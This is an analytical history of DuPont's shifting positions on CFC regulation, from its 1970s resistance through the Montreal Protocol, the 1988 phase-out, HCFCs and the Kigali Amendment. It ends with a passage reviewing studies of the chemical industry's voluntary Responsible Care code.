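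DuPont spent about $70 million on research into CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its public account of the results was discouraging. Ted Parson, a law professor who wrote a history of ozone policy, summarized the company's 1979 report for Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). By his account, DuPont said that substitutes were possible in principle, but that all had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and would need ten years of research. Parson thinks DuPont wanted its audience to conclude that the task was nearly hopeless.

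In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend its limits beyond spray cans and eventually to ban CFCs. DuPont helped organize companies that made or used CFCs into the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which opposed the plan. The threat of regulation soon faded because President Reagan's administration disliked new rules and the National Academy of Sciences lowered its prediction of ozone loss from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. By about 1981 DuPont and its competitors had stopped their research.

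Richard Heckert, who later became DuPont's chairman, said the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". He was probably right about the market, since a company that paid double for its refrigerant would bear the whole cost while everyone on earth shared the benefit. A rule could have solved this collective-action problem, but DuPont had just helped to defeat such a rule.

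### The change of position in September 1986

In May 1985 British scientists reported a steep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which soon became known as the ozone hole. They blamed CFCs, though other scientists disagreed about the cause. Meanwhile, CFC sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had grown enough to replace the lost spray-can sales, and world production was back to its mid-1970s level.

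In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to calculate what continued growth in CFC production would do to the ozone layer. They used models similar to those in a recent report by the World Meteorological Organization and found significant ozone losses in almost every case. The company's internal assessment concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. Maxwell and Briscoe write that Steed and Kevin Fay, the director of the Alliance, also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted first.

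DuPont let the Alliance speak first, and in August the Alliance cautiously endorsed something like a freeze. In September DuPont published its own statement, signed by Joseph Glas, the head of its Freon division. The company still saw no immediate danger from current emissions. But the models predicted serious ozone losses if emissions grew to between three and five times their current level, and nobody could say what rate of growth was safe, so DuPont thought it would be "prudent to limit" emissions worldwide. It supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention, a 1985 treaty on the ozone layer that set no limits, and wanted any further American rules to be consistent with international agreements.

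That December, a newsletter by Montague reported a stronger reason from a DuPont spokesman, who had said the company changed its position because of new findings that CFCs destroy ozone and the discovery of the annual ozone loss over the South Pole. The September statement does not mention the South Pole, and it cites measurements showing no lasting change in the world's ozone. In that statement, at least, DuPont accepted a limit because the risk was uncertain, and did not concede that the condition in its 1975 pledge had been met.

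DuPont also predicted in the statement that companies could introduce substitutes in volume in about five years if customers or governments gave them a reason to. By Parson's account, DuPont had said in 1979 that the research would take ten years, and it had done none since. Its estimates apparently depended on both the chemistry and whether it wanted a rule.

### Making the Montreal Protocol

Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls that few observers in 1986 and 1987 thought governments could agree on strong controls. DuPont may therefore have expected a weak treaty when it endorsed an international limit. The American delegation instead set out to eliminate CFCs. The EPA wanted to do so within ten years, while DuPont officials preferred 20 to 30. According to Parson, the American companies "screamed bloody murder" that they had never agreed to deep cuts, and felt that the government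 was punishing them for accepting a mild limit.

They could not easily abandon the treaty, because Congress might restrict CFCs without one. Senators John Chafee and Max Baucus introduced bills to do so, and in May 1987 Benedick told Chafee at a hearing that the bills had helped in the negotiations. Trade officials also expected American rules, and in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Questions to Be Raised At DPC Meeting* (1987) they asked whether the treaty could take effect "within the timeframe we expect for EPA regulation". They doubted it could, because 28 countries had signed the Vienna Convention but only six to eight had ratified it.

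European producers suspected that DuPont had changed sides because it had found a good substitute. They reluctantly accepted a limit on world production, but only one that left some room for growth. Britain was their strongest ally among the governments. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) draws on Benedick's memoir to explain how the resistance weakened. Britain gave up the presidency of the European Community, and three countries that favored controls, Germany, Denmark and Belgium, led the Community's negotiators. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancer removed, unexpectedly overruled opponents of the treaty in his own administration.

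On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol. According to a later Clinton White House summary, members had to freeze CFC production at the 1986 level by 1989 and halve it by 1998. They also had to freeze production of halons, related chemicals used to fight fires. Developing countries that used little of either got ten more years. Expert panels would regularly review the science and the available technology so that governments could tighten the limits later. The treaty did not restrict HCFCs, which chemical companies hoped to sell as substitutes.

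To deal with free riders, the treaty's members restricted their trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out and threatened to ban products made with CFCs as well. A country that stayed out could therefore no longer expect to sell freely to members. DuPont's support had depended on assurances from American officials that the treaty would give European producers no advantage.

DuPont came to support the Montreal Protocol even though it disliked the size of the cuts. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that the company preferred a treaty weakened by compromise to an American law that would have ended CFC production sooner. Coal-burning utilities later gave the same kind of defensive support to the 2009 climate bill.

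### Heckert's refusal and the phase-out

Soon after the signing, scientists published measurements from aircraft that had flown through the ozone hole. They had found chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, and this was strong evidence that CFCs were to blame. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs.

Heckert, by now chairman, refused in a letter that the Greenpeace leaflet quotes and dates to 4 March. He wrote that DuPont stood by its 1975 commitment, but that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" and there was "no available measure" of how much CFCs had contributed to any change in ozone. The leaflet is a hostile source, but the date it gives for the letter agrees with NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a timeline that puts the refusal three weeks before the phase-out.

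On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists who had reviewed the measurements, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. Earlier models had predicted losses like these only in the long term. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. He and Steed told Glas that the stratosphere would recover only if the world stopped making nearly all CFCs. DuPont's senior managers agreed, and on 24 March the company announced that it would phase out production.

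McFarland's place on the panel makes Heckert's letter harder to understand, because Heckert denied the need for large cuts only 11 days before the publication of a report that his own company's scientist had helped to write. He may not have known what the report would say, since members of such panels often keep their findings confidential until publication, but if he did, he misled the senators.

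The announcement also left DuPont some freedom. It set no timetable, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* pointed out, and made the phase-out depend on substitutes becoming available. Later that year, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, Glas committed the company to completing the phase-out by the turn of the century and urged governments to begin reviewing the treaty's limits immediately.

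### Did DuPont follow the science?

Glas wrote that DuPont's position had always evolved with the best available scientific information. The timing of the phase-out decision is the best evidence for his claim. Prices, profit margins and patents did not change between 4 and 24 March 1988, but the ozone measurements did. Dwight Bedsole, another DuPont official, told Congress that nobody had discussed the effect on "the financial end of the business" that week.

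In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) draws on more than 35 interviews to conclude that a network of atmospheric scientists and officials in several countries gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped them write their policies. The network's greatest success was in influencing the US government and DuPont, because other governments and companies then had to respond to them. McFarland is a good example of how this influence could work, as he sat on the panel with outside scientists and then advised DuPont's managers.

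The science may explain why DuPont changed its mind, but it does not explain why DuPont moved before its rivals, since European producers could read the same published research. Andersen and colleagues describe ICI as skeptical, obstructive and slow to accept the science even after governments signed the Protocol. Andersen worked on the problem at the EPA and was hardly neutral, but ICI clearly moved later than DuPont. ICI faced less pressure from its own government and still had spray-can sales to protect.

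### Did DuPont expect to make more money?

Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont came to support limits because CFCs earned poor profits. The company had too much capacity, so it had to give its large customers deep discounts. It expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Each would need a difficult manufacturing process and hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, so only a few large chemical companies could compete. But customers would not pay such prices while they could still buy CFCs, and only governments could restrict those sales.

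DuPont could make more money selling substitutes than CFCs, even if it sold less. CFCs cost about $1.50 a kilogram in 1987. If DuPont kept 5 percent of the price as profit, it made $7.50 on 100 kilograms. Suppose customers bought only 40 kilograms of a substitute at $7.50 a kilogram, and DuPont kept 10 percent. It would then make $30, four times as much. Customers could probably afford the higher price because refrigerant was a tiny part of the cost of their products. If a $500 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFC, a tenfold increase in the refrigerant's price would add $9 to its cost.

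The profit margins in this example are invented, and estimates of the price differed. In 1987 a team of experts working with the EPA expected substitutes to cost only three to five times as much as CFCs to produce. Glas did speak of "a tremendous market potential" with 70 percent of a $3 billion business about to disappear through regulation. But the Greenpeace leaflet quotes this remark without a date, and it shows only that he saw an opportunity in the rules, not that DuPont had supported them for that reason.

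Another commercial theory is that DuPont's patents on CFCs were running out. Mostafa Tolba, who led the United Nations Environment Programme, said in 1990 that the industry had supported the treaty because patents no longer protected CFCs and new compounds would be more profitable. DuPont officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that patents had not influenced them. The dates support the officials, at least for the original CFCs. American patents then lasted 17 years, so General Motors' patents from around 1928 had expired by the late 1940s. The lack of patents can help explain why CFCs earned so little, but not why DuPont changed its position in 1986.

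### Did it already have a substitute?

The most damaging version of the commercial theory is that DuPont had secretly found a good substitute and used the treaty to defeat its European rivals. Parson traces this claim to a 1993 article that repeated what ICI executives had said in interviews. He does not name the article, but his description fits one by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner in the same journal and year. In their later article, Maxwell and Briscoe report the Europeans' suspicion without endorsing it and describe DuPont's progress on substitutes by 1986 as limited.

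Parson is sure that there was no breakthrough. He says the advances that made substitutes practical began in early 1988, after governments had agreed to cut CFCs by half, and that companies made these advances because they feared the cuts. He also says the industry's endorsement of mild limits in August 1986 was a response to scientific evidence and "not a bit about availability of alternatives".

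A reply in *Lost in ozone again* (2011) calls Parson's claims "way overstated". DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement for Freon in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. It also applied for more than 20 patents on substitutes around the time of the Protocol. Dialogue Earth uses the same patents to argue that DuPont could back regulation only because the technology existed.

These patents prove that DuPont knew which molecule it wanted and had one way to make it, but not that the compound was cheap or safe. Two days after the 1988 announcement, the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that HFC-134a still faced at least five years of tests. Steed told the newspaper that another promising substitute, for cleaning electronics, had recently turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals.

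To test the theory that companies had been hiding finished inventions, Dugoua counted American patents and scientific articles that mentioned any of 14 possible substitutes. If the theory were right, patents should have jumped as soon as the treaty made those inventions valuable. She found few patents before 1987 and a gradual increase afterward. Compared with other industrial chemicals, patents on the substitutes rose by about 400 percent by one method and 135 percent by another, so the size of the treaty's effect is uncertain. Her totals also cover the whole industry, so a handful of important DuPont patents might not be noticeable in them.

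DuPont's research budget is more direct evidence. Falkner reports that DuPont revived its research program in 1986 and committed over $30 million in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989, compared with an average of about $14 million a year in the late 1970s. DuPont might have spent some of this money perfecting a secret product, but a company that already had one would have wanted a quick deadline for its rivals, and DuPont asked for 20 to 30 years.

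Most of Maxwell and Briscoe's explanation holds even if DuPont had no secret substitute. Given its experience and resources, DuPont could expect to do well in a research race even without a finished product. Parson's evidence is mainly about when the technology arrived, so it does not show that DuPont's managers ignored the profits they might make from it. But Maxwell and Briscoe relied heavily on DuPont officials who described their reasoning years later, when they knew the outcome.

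### What DuPont wanted in 1986

DuPont endorsed a limit about three months after its scientists began their modelling, when its staff also expected new American regulation. The timing alone does not show how much each influenced the decision. The company's earlier behavior suggests that regulation mattered, because it paid for research on substitutes when regulation looked likely in the 1970s, stopped when the threat faded, and began again when the threat returned.

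The freeze DuPont sought was a mild rule. It would have stopped the growth that worried Steed and McFarland, but CFCs would have kept building up in the atmosphere. It would have cost DuPont little at first, and with demand growing, it might have raised the price of CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe say outsiders could have seen the freeze as a way to prop up a poor business. They believe DuPont already saw it as a first step toward substitutes, since customers would not stay loyal to a product they might be unable to buy.

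DuPont's conduct over the following year looks defensive. In 1987 it told Congress that there was no crisis that called for "unilateral regulation", and it resisted the faster timetable until it had to choose between the treaty and a stricter American law. A company that mainly wanted to burden its rivals would have had less reason to resist.

DuPont considered both ozone losses and the threat of regulation, according to the evidence about its internal discussions. Fear of an American law best explains why DuPont asked in 1986 for a mild limit that would also bind its European competitors. The modelling probably persuaded managers that they could no longer defend unlimited growth. They also had less to lose because profits from CFCs were poor.

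### What it wanted in 1988

Fear of regulation explains less of the second decision, because DuPont had a treaty it could accept. The EPA had pushed for a complete phase-out during the negotiations, but its administrator did not say until September 1988 that countries must go beyond the Protocol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). DuPont still faced some political pressure in March. Members of Congress had been asking for a stronger treaty since November, and the company's officials knew that the panel's findings would speed up the timetable.

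The phase-out was riskier for DuPont than the freeze. DuPont dominated the $2.7 billion CFC market and could lose that position if its substitutes failed their safety tests. The phase-out also upset customers, who had fought regulation alongside DuPont and owned billions of dollars' worth of equipment that needed CFCs. By August, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*, one customer hoped that other producers would make up for the lost supply. Still, DuPont was giving up less than its whole CFC business, because the treaty already required countries to halve production by 1998.

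People inside the company had several reasons to support the decision. Steed and McFarland thought that ozone would not recover without it. Malloy, a vice-president, argued that other producers would announce their own withdrawal if DuPont did not, and he wanted DuPont to get most of the public credit. Bedsole may have been right that nobody talked about money that week, since managers had worked through the commercial case two years earlier. *Making of the Ozone Hole* (Abbotts, 1990) recounts that when Glas told his children about the decision, they replied, "Dad, that's fantastic". He said that it felt good to be doing something important, which could be true even if he also expected to profit from it.

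DuPont raised its research spending even after the attention passed. In 1991, when new measurements showed ozone disappearing faster than expected, it brought forward its own deadline for phasing out CFCs to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). By then it was preparing to sell substitutes, so an earlier deadline also suited its business.

Maxwell and Briscoe think the announcement only sped up a change that DuPont had begun in 1986, while a Harvard Business School case study calls the announcement the critical turning point. Mike Harris of ICI, a competitor, agreed with the first view, saying it had been clear for some time that fully halogenated CFCs, the most damaging kind, would eventually disappear. But "eventually" could have meant 20 or 30 years, the period DuPont had asked for in the negotiations. Heckert was still defending continued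 production on 4 March, so the panel's report probably brought the decision forward by at least months, and perhaps years.

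## What the CFC rules did to production, profits and ozone

The 50 percent cut that governments agreed to in Montreal in 1987 was too small to stop CFCs from building up in the atmosphere. Over the next five years the treaty's members replaced it with a complete phase-out and then brought the deadline forward.

### How a partial cut became a phase-out

| Decision | CFCs in industrialized countries | HCFCs |
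|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | 20 percent cut in 1993, 50 percent in 1998 | No limit |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | Non-binding aim to end use by 2040, or by 2020 if possible |
| United States, early 1992 | End by the close of 1995 | Limits already in the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End by 2030 |
| Vienna, 1995 | No change | End by 2020, with ten more years of supplies for existing equipment |

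Early in 1989 the European Community decided to stop making the main CFCs by 2000. President George H. W. Bush made the same promise a day later, if safe substitutes were available. At the London meeting in June 1990 the Europeans wanted to end production by 1997, while the United States and Japan insisted on 2000. Falkner traces much of this difference to the companies. DuPont doubted it could meet the earlier date, but Hoechst, Germany's largest producer, had already announced that it would stop by 1995. Hoechst and Solvay, the only other German producer, also asked their government to seek cuts across Europe so that competitors would face the same rules.

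Developing countries were harder to persuade. They objected to paying for a problem they had not caused, since industrialized countries used over 80 percent of the world's CFCs. But their own use was growing quickly, so the treaty could fail without them. The treaty's trade restrictions already gave them a reason to join. Gareau (2010) explains in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* that members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members after one year, and products containing CFCs after about four. Non-members that obeyed the limits could still trade.

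The restrictions did not help poor countries pay for new equipment, so in London the richer members agreed to set up a fund for this. They also promised to make the new technology easier to obtain but refused to force companies to license it, and that refusal protected DuPont's position. The fund is still operating. In November 2026, members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

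### How substitutes shortened the timetable

European spray-can makers were among the first to switch from CFCs. CFC producers offered them HCFC-22, but companies such as Johnson Wax chose propellants that did not harm ozone at all and advertised their cans as "ozone friendly". Competitors followed, and most of the industry moved to hydrocarbons, which required new equipment but cost less than HCFCs.

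Electronics firms surprised nearly everyone by finding ways to do without CFC-113, which they used to clean circuit boards. Chemical companies considered it the hardest of the common CFCs to replace, and the US military required CFC solvents in the electronics it bought. In 1988 AT&T and Petroferm announced that a naturally derived product could clean the boards instead. Other manufacturers used water-based solutions or changed their processes so that the boards needed no cleaning. An environmental manager at one large firm told Maxwell and Briscoe, "We figured we would be better off moving at our own pace." World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

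Refrigerator and air-conditioner makers mostly waited for the chemical companies, with which they had close ties. The chemical companies competed to sell substitutes, but thirteen CFC producers pooled their toxicity and environmental testing in late 1987 and early 1988. DuPont committed more to its own research than any other producer. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make HFC-134a on a commercial scale before 1993. A year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990, a few months ahead of ICI.

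Each advance made the next deadline easier to accept. In 1989 the treaty's technology panel, which included industry experts, reported that countries could cut the main CFCs by more than 95 percent by 2000. Governments agreed to a full phase-out in London the following year. In 1991 the panel expected consumption to fall to half its 1986 level in 1992, three years ahead of the London schedule, and thought nearly all of it could end between 1995 and 1997. Governments meeting in Copenhagen set the phase-out for 1996. By then a stricter deadline cost little to firms that had already converted, and it also bound competitors that had not.

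Falkner argues from this history that companies' technical decisions shaped the treaty at least as much as the treaty forced companies to innovate. But measured ozone loss was also getting worse. In April 1991 the EPA reported that ozone was disappearing about twice as fast as the treaty's scientists had estimated, and the Senate later voted 96 to 0 to phase out the chemicals as fast as possible. Governments also ended halon production in industrialized countries by 1994, before companies had fully commercialized the alternatives. Users had been releasing much of their halon unnecessarily, and they could draw on large existing stocks for real fires.

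### What DuPont gained and lost

DuPont had fewer competitors after the change. The three smallest American producers had been sold by 1989. Gareau writes that HCFCs earned producers up to ten times the returns of CFCs, although the substitutes cost more to make. DuPont kept its customers in refrigeration and air conditioning, which it expected to provide most of its growth.

DuPont lost the electronics business, the most profitable part of its remaining CFC trade, to processes that used none of its products. Spray-can makers and some foam makers also stopped buying from it for good. The company had expected to sell a smaller volume of substitutes than of CFCs, but the market shrank faster than it had planned.

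Environmental groups persuaded Congress to impose a windfall profits tax on CFCs, which took some of the money DuPont might have made during the transition. When a government limits supply, the companies still allowed to produce can charge more. Suppose a kilogram of CFC costs $1.40 to make and sells for $1.50. If production halves and buyers bid the price up to $3, the profit on each kilogram rises from 10 cents to $1.60, so the company earns eight times as much from half the output. In this example, a tax of $1.50 a kilogram would bring the profit back to 10 cents. The company could not pass the tax on, because scarcity had already pushed the price as high as buyers would pay.

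DuPont eventually moved away from CFCs faster than some of its customers could. It planned to stop making them in 1994, when American carmakers were only beginning to introduce air conditioners that used HFC-134a, and 140 million cars on the road still needed CFCs for repairs. The government, afraid that drivers would blame it for higher bills, asked DuPont to continue for another year, and the carmakers got the extension.

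Maxwell and Briscoe count DuPont among the winners but do not total these gains and losses, so it is hard to say whether the company made more money than it would have from an unregulated CFC business. Falkner thinks the treaty was only a second-best result for the producers, who had to pay for the conversion. CFCs provided just 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987, so the company could afford the risk.

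### The defense of HCFCs

DuPont's support for regulation did not extend to HCFCs, which it hoped would meet as much as 40 percent of future demand for CFCs. When environmental groups proposed banning many HCFCs, Dwight Bedsole urged Congress in 1990 to be skeptical of claims that other technologies could do every job in the near term. DuPont also argued that even the possibility of a ban would discourage companies from investing in substitutes, and that customers would then keep using CFCs. It had given similar warnings about the lack of alternatives when it defended CFCs in the 1970s.

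This time it had a better case. By weight, HCFCs do between 2 and 10 percent as much damage to ozone as CFCs. A factory that used CFCs for one extra year because it could not get HCFCs would therefore do as much harm as if it had used the same weight of HCFCs each year for 10 to 50 years. Using HCFCs temporarily could protect the ozone layer, provided that the use was temporary and nothing better was available.

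A better alternative soon became available for household refrigerators. In 1992 Greenpeace arranged for a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons. Large German manufacturers attacked the idea and then adopted it, and by 1996 hydrocarbon models had 90 percent of the German household market. Safety rules effectively kept them out of the United States, where manufacturers also thought they used more energy. DuPont was partly right about the limits of the alternatives, because hydrocarbons did not replace the chemical companies' products in large commercial systems.

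The companies' views on HCFCs matched their investments. DuPont and Atochem had expanded production of HCFCs and wanted plenty of time to sell them. ICI had added no HCFC capacity and told the British government that an early switch to HFCs was feasible. As a result, the European Community, which had resisted strict limits on CFCs, began to press for earlier limits on HCFCs than the United States would accept. American negotiators at Copenhagen won permission to use HCFCs in the air conditioners of large buildings until 2030.

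Congress was less accommodating, and its 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act included an eventual ban on HCFC-22. By 1991 DuPont accepted limits on the most damaging HCFCs but still defended less damaging ones such as HCFC-123. DuPont therefore supported rules that closed the market for its old product but resisted those that threatened the replacement before it had recovered its investment in it. A firm that cared only about ozone would have had less reason to resist, though it might still have asked for a delay.

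### Methyl bromide

Methyl bromide is a fumigant that farmers inject into soil to kill pests before planting. It also destroys ozone, and some scientists calculated that each 10 percent cut in emissions could help the ozone layer as much as bringing the CFC phase-out forward by up to three years. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 tonnes, almost 40 percent of the world total. Half of the US amount went to tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California.

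Industrialized countries agreed to end the use of methyl bromide by 2005, but American growers won exemptions that continued well beyond that date. Gareau emphasizes that the grounds for an exemption had changed. A use of CFCs had to be "essential" to health, safety or the functioning of society, as with asthma inhalers, whereas a use of methyl bromide could be "critical" if losing it would seriously disrupt the market for the growers concerned. In 2003 the United States threatened to leave the treaty.

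Gareau attributes the delay to the lack of economic reward. DuPont could sell a refrigerator maker a new refrigerant at a higher price, but the makers of methyl bromide had no comparable replacement to sell. Growers would bear the cost directly and feared losing sales to foreign competitors. The treaty's experts, some of whom had ties to the methyl bromide industry, also disagreed about whether the alternatives worked. The effect of profit is hard to isolate because better alternatives would also have settled much of the technical argument.

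### HFCs and the Kigali Amendment

HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. By 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because they were replacing CFCs and HCFCs. That October the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to phase down HFCs. Industrialized countries must cut production and consumption by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries must cut them by 80 or 85 percent by the mid-2040s.

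American chemical makers supported the Kigali Amendment and the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, which ordered the same 85 percent cut in the United States. They included Honeywell and Chemours, the company that took over DuPont's refrigerants in 2015. Both held patents on newer refrigerants that warm the climate far less. As with CFCs, the producers backed limits on a chemical once they had a more expensive replacement to sell.

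The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the treaty's 198 members have ratified the agreement. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. If countries keep to the schedule, they should avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

### The recovery of the ozone layer

Countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Ozone Secretariat's count. The atmosphere has responded slowly because CFCs last so long. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount of these substances over Antarctica has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole. The 2022 UN assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The full 2026 assessment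 is due at the end of the year.

A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to this recovery. At its worst in 2025, the hole was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010, according to WMO (2026). But the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of measurements. NOAA (2026), the US agency that monitors the atmosphere, attributed this to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which kept the air cold enough for ozone-destroying reactions. Paul Newman of the University of Maryland estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000.

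Air measurements have also exposed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising, although countries were supposed to have stopped making it. Axios' *UN report* (2023) gives factories in northeastern China as the main source and says the emissions fell significantly after 2018. Monitoring stations downwind can detect the gas even if a government submits false production figures or fails to notice an illegal factory. Some regions still have too few stations, and the treaty's members could not agree at their November 2026 meeting on how to set up more.

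Some of the remaining emissions are legal. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that companies use as raw materials for other products, because its drafters assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Together with space debris, they could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

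### How much difference DuPont made

Falkner believes corporate decisions did more than science or politics to make a complete phase-out seem possible, and he calls DuPont's March 1988 announcement the key event. That probably gives DuPont too much credit. The company acted nine days after the Ozone Trends Panel published findings that every government could read, and American negotiators had already wanted to eliminate CFCs. Spray-can makers and electronics firms then found their own ways to do without CFCs.

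DuPont's support mattered mainly because it weakened the case against the treaty. Its 1986 forecast of substitutes within about five years made it hard for European producers to argue that replacing CFCs was impossible. Governments had no research programs of their own and depended on the chemical companies to tell them what was feasible. If DuPont had kept insisting that substitutes were distant and impractical, Britain and France would have had a much stronger argument for delay, and refrigerator makers would have had nothing to switch to.

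The United States would probably have restricted CFCs anyway, given the ozone hole and the bills before Congress, and consumers would have kept up the pressure over spray cans. A worldwide phase-out might then have come a few years later. If countries had stayed at 50 percent of 1986 production for two extra years, they would have added as much CFC as they made in all of 1986, and some of it would have stayed in the air for more than a century. The delay would have done serious harm, but much less than having no treaty. Without a treaty, by an estimate that Gareau repeats, the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere would have lost half their ozone by 2050.

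## Chemical companies that asked for law after a voluntary code

In December 1984, poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry responded with a voluntary code called Responsible Care. After the attacks of September 2001, the trade association that ran the code added security requirements to it and then asked Congress to impose similar requirements on companies that had not joined.

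### What Responsible Care asked of its members

The Bhopal disaster hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

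The American Chemistry Council, formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association, dates its Responsible Care program to 1988, though members did not ratify it until October 1989. All of the association's roughly 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, had to take part. The program's six codes set out over 100 management practices on pollution, process safety, workers' health, emergency planning, distribution and the safe use of products.

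The codes required companies to have certain procedures but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, required "ongoing reduction" of waste without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so by the time of King and Lenox's study. Competition law also limited how harshly rivals could punish one another. In what one board member called a "velvet glove, but no iron fist" approach, the association relied mainly on embarrassing the executives of slow companies in front of their peers.

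### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested the code using the emissions reports that factories must file with the EPA. Their data covered 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. The number of participating firms grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and these firms owned about a third of the plants.

Because some chemicals are far more poisonous than others, King and Lenox divided the pounds of each chemical a plant emitted by the smallest spill that companies had to report as an emergency. That threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a plant that emitted 10 pounds of arsenic scored 10, while one that emitted 10,000 pounds of the alcohol scored 2. They then compared each plant's score with the score they would expect for its size and line of business that year.

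Members polluted more than similar firms when the program began, and afterward they improved more slowly. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and only about 2 among members, according to one of King and Lenox's estimates.

These results are stronger evidence that the code failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference in relative improvement was no longer statistically significant, although that method relied on only the few firms that joined or left. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other firms in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were.

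### Who joins a code without penalties

Economists would expect such a code to suffer from adverse selection, meaning that it attracts some of the wrong companies. If outsiders cannot tell good members from bad ones, a dirty company has the most to gain from joining, because it can hide among cleaner companies and, after an accident, cite its membership as proof that it followed accepted practice. King and Lenox's finding that dirtier firms were more likely to belong fits this account. However, they found no sign that dirty firms were rushing to join after 1990 or that clean ones were leaving.

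A company can also free ride by joining the code and adopting the paperwork but skipping the expensive work, or by staying out and enjoying the industry's better reputation without paying anything. Barnett and King found that the code reduced the harm that spilled over from members to the wider industry, so companies outside it did benefit. King also reports, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that the code raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears. If so, the code was valuable to the industry whether or not it reduced pollution, and members had less reason to make it strict.

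### Later studies and outside certification

Companies chose whether to join, which complicates comparing members with non-members. If those that found pollution hardest to cut joined to get help, the code would look worse than it was. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this by predicting membership partly from the characteristics of a company's other plants. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead its owner to join but would not directly reduce pollution at the owner's plant in Louisiana.

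A study of 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 found that membership in the voluntary code raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. The exact figure is doubtful, because an earlier version of the study, which measured pollution per employee, found increases of 7 to 9 percent, and only in some of its calculations. Neither version found that members had cut pollution more than other companies on average.

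The same two economists found a much better result for accidents than for pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A second method gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment, whereas emissions mostly harm the neighbors. A company would then have reason to follow good advice about explosions even if nobody could punish it for ignoring it.

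When a newspaper reported the criticism of Responsible Care in 2002, the association replied that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005 it also required members to get certified by outside auditors. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and detected no effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

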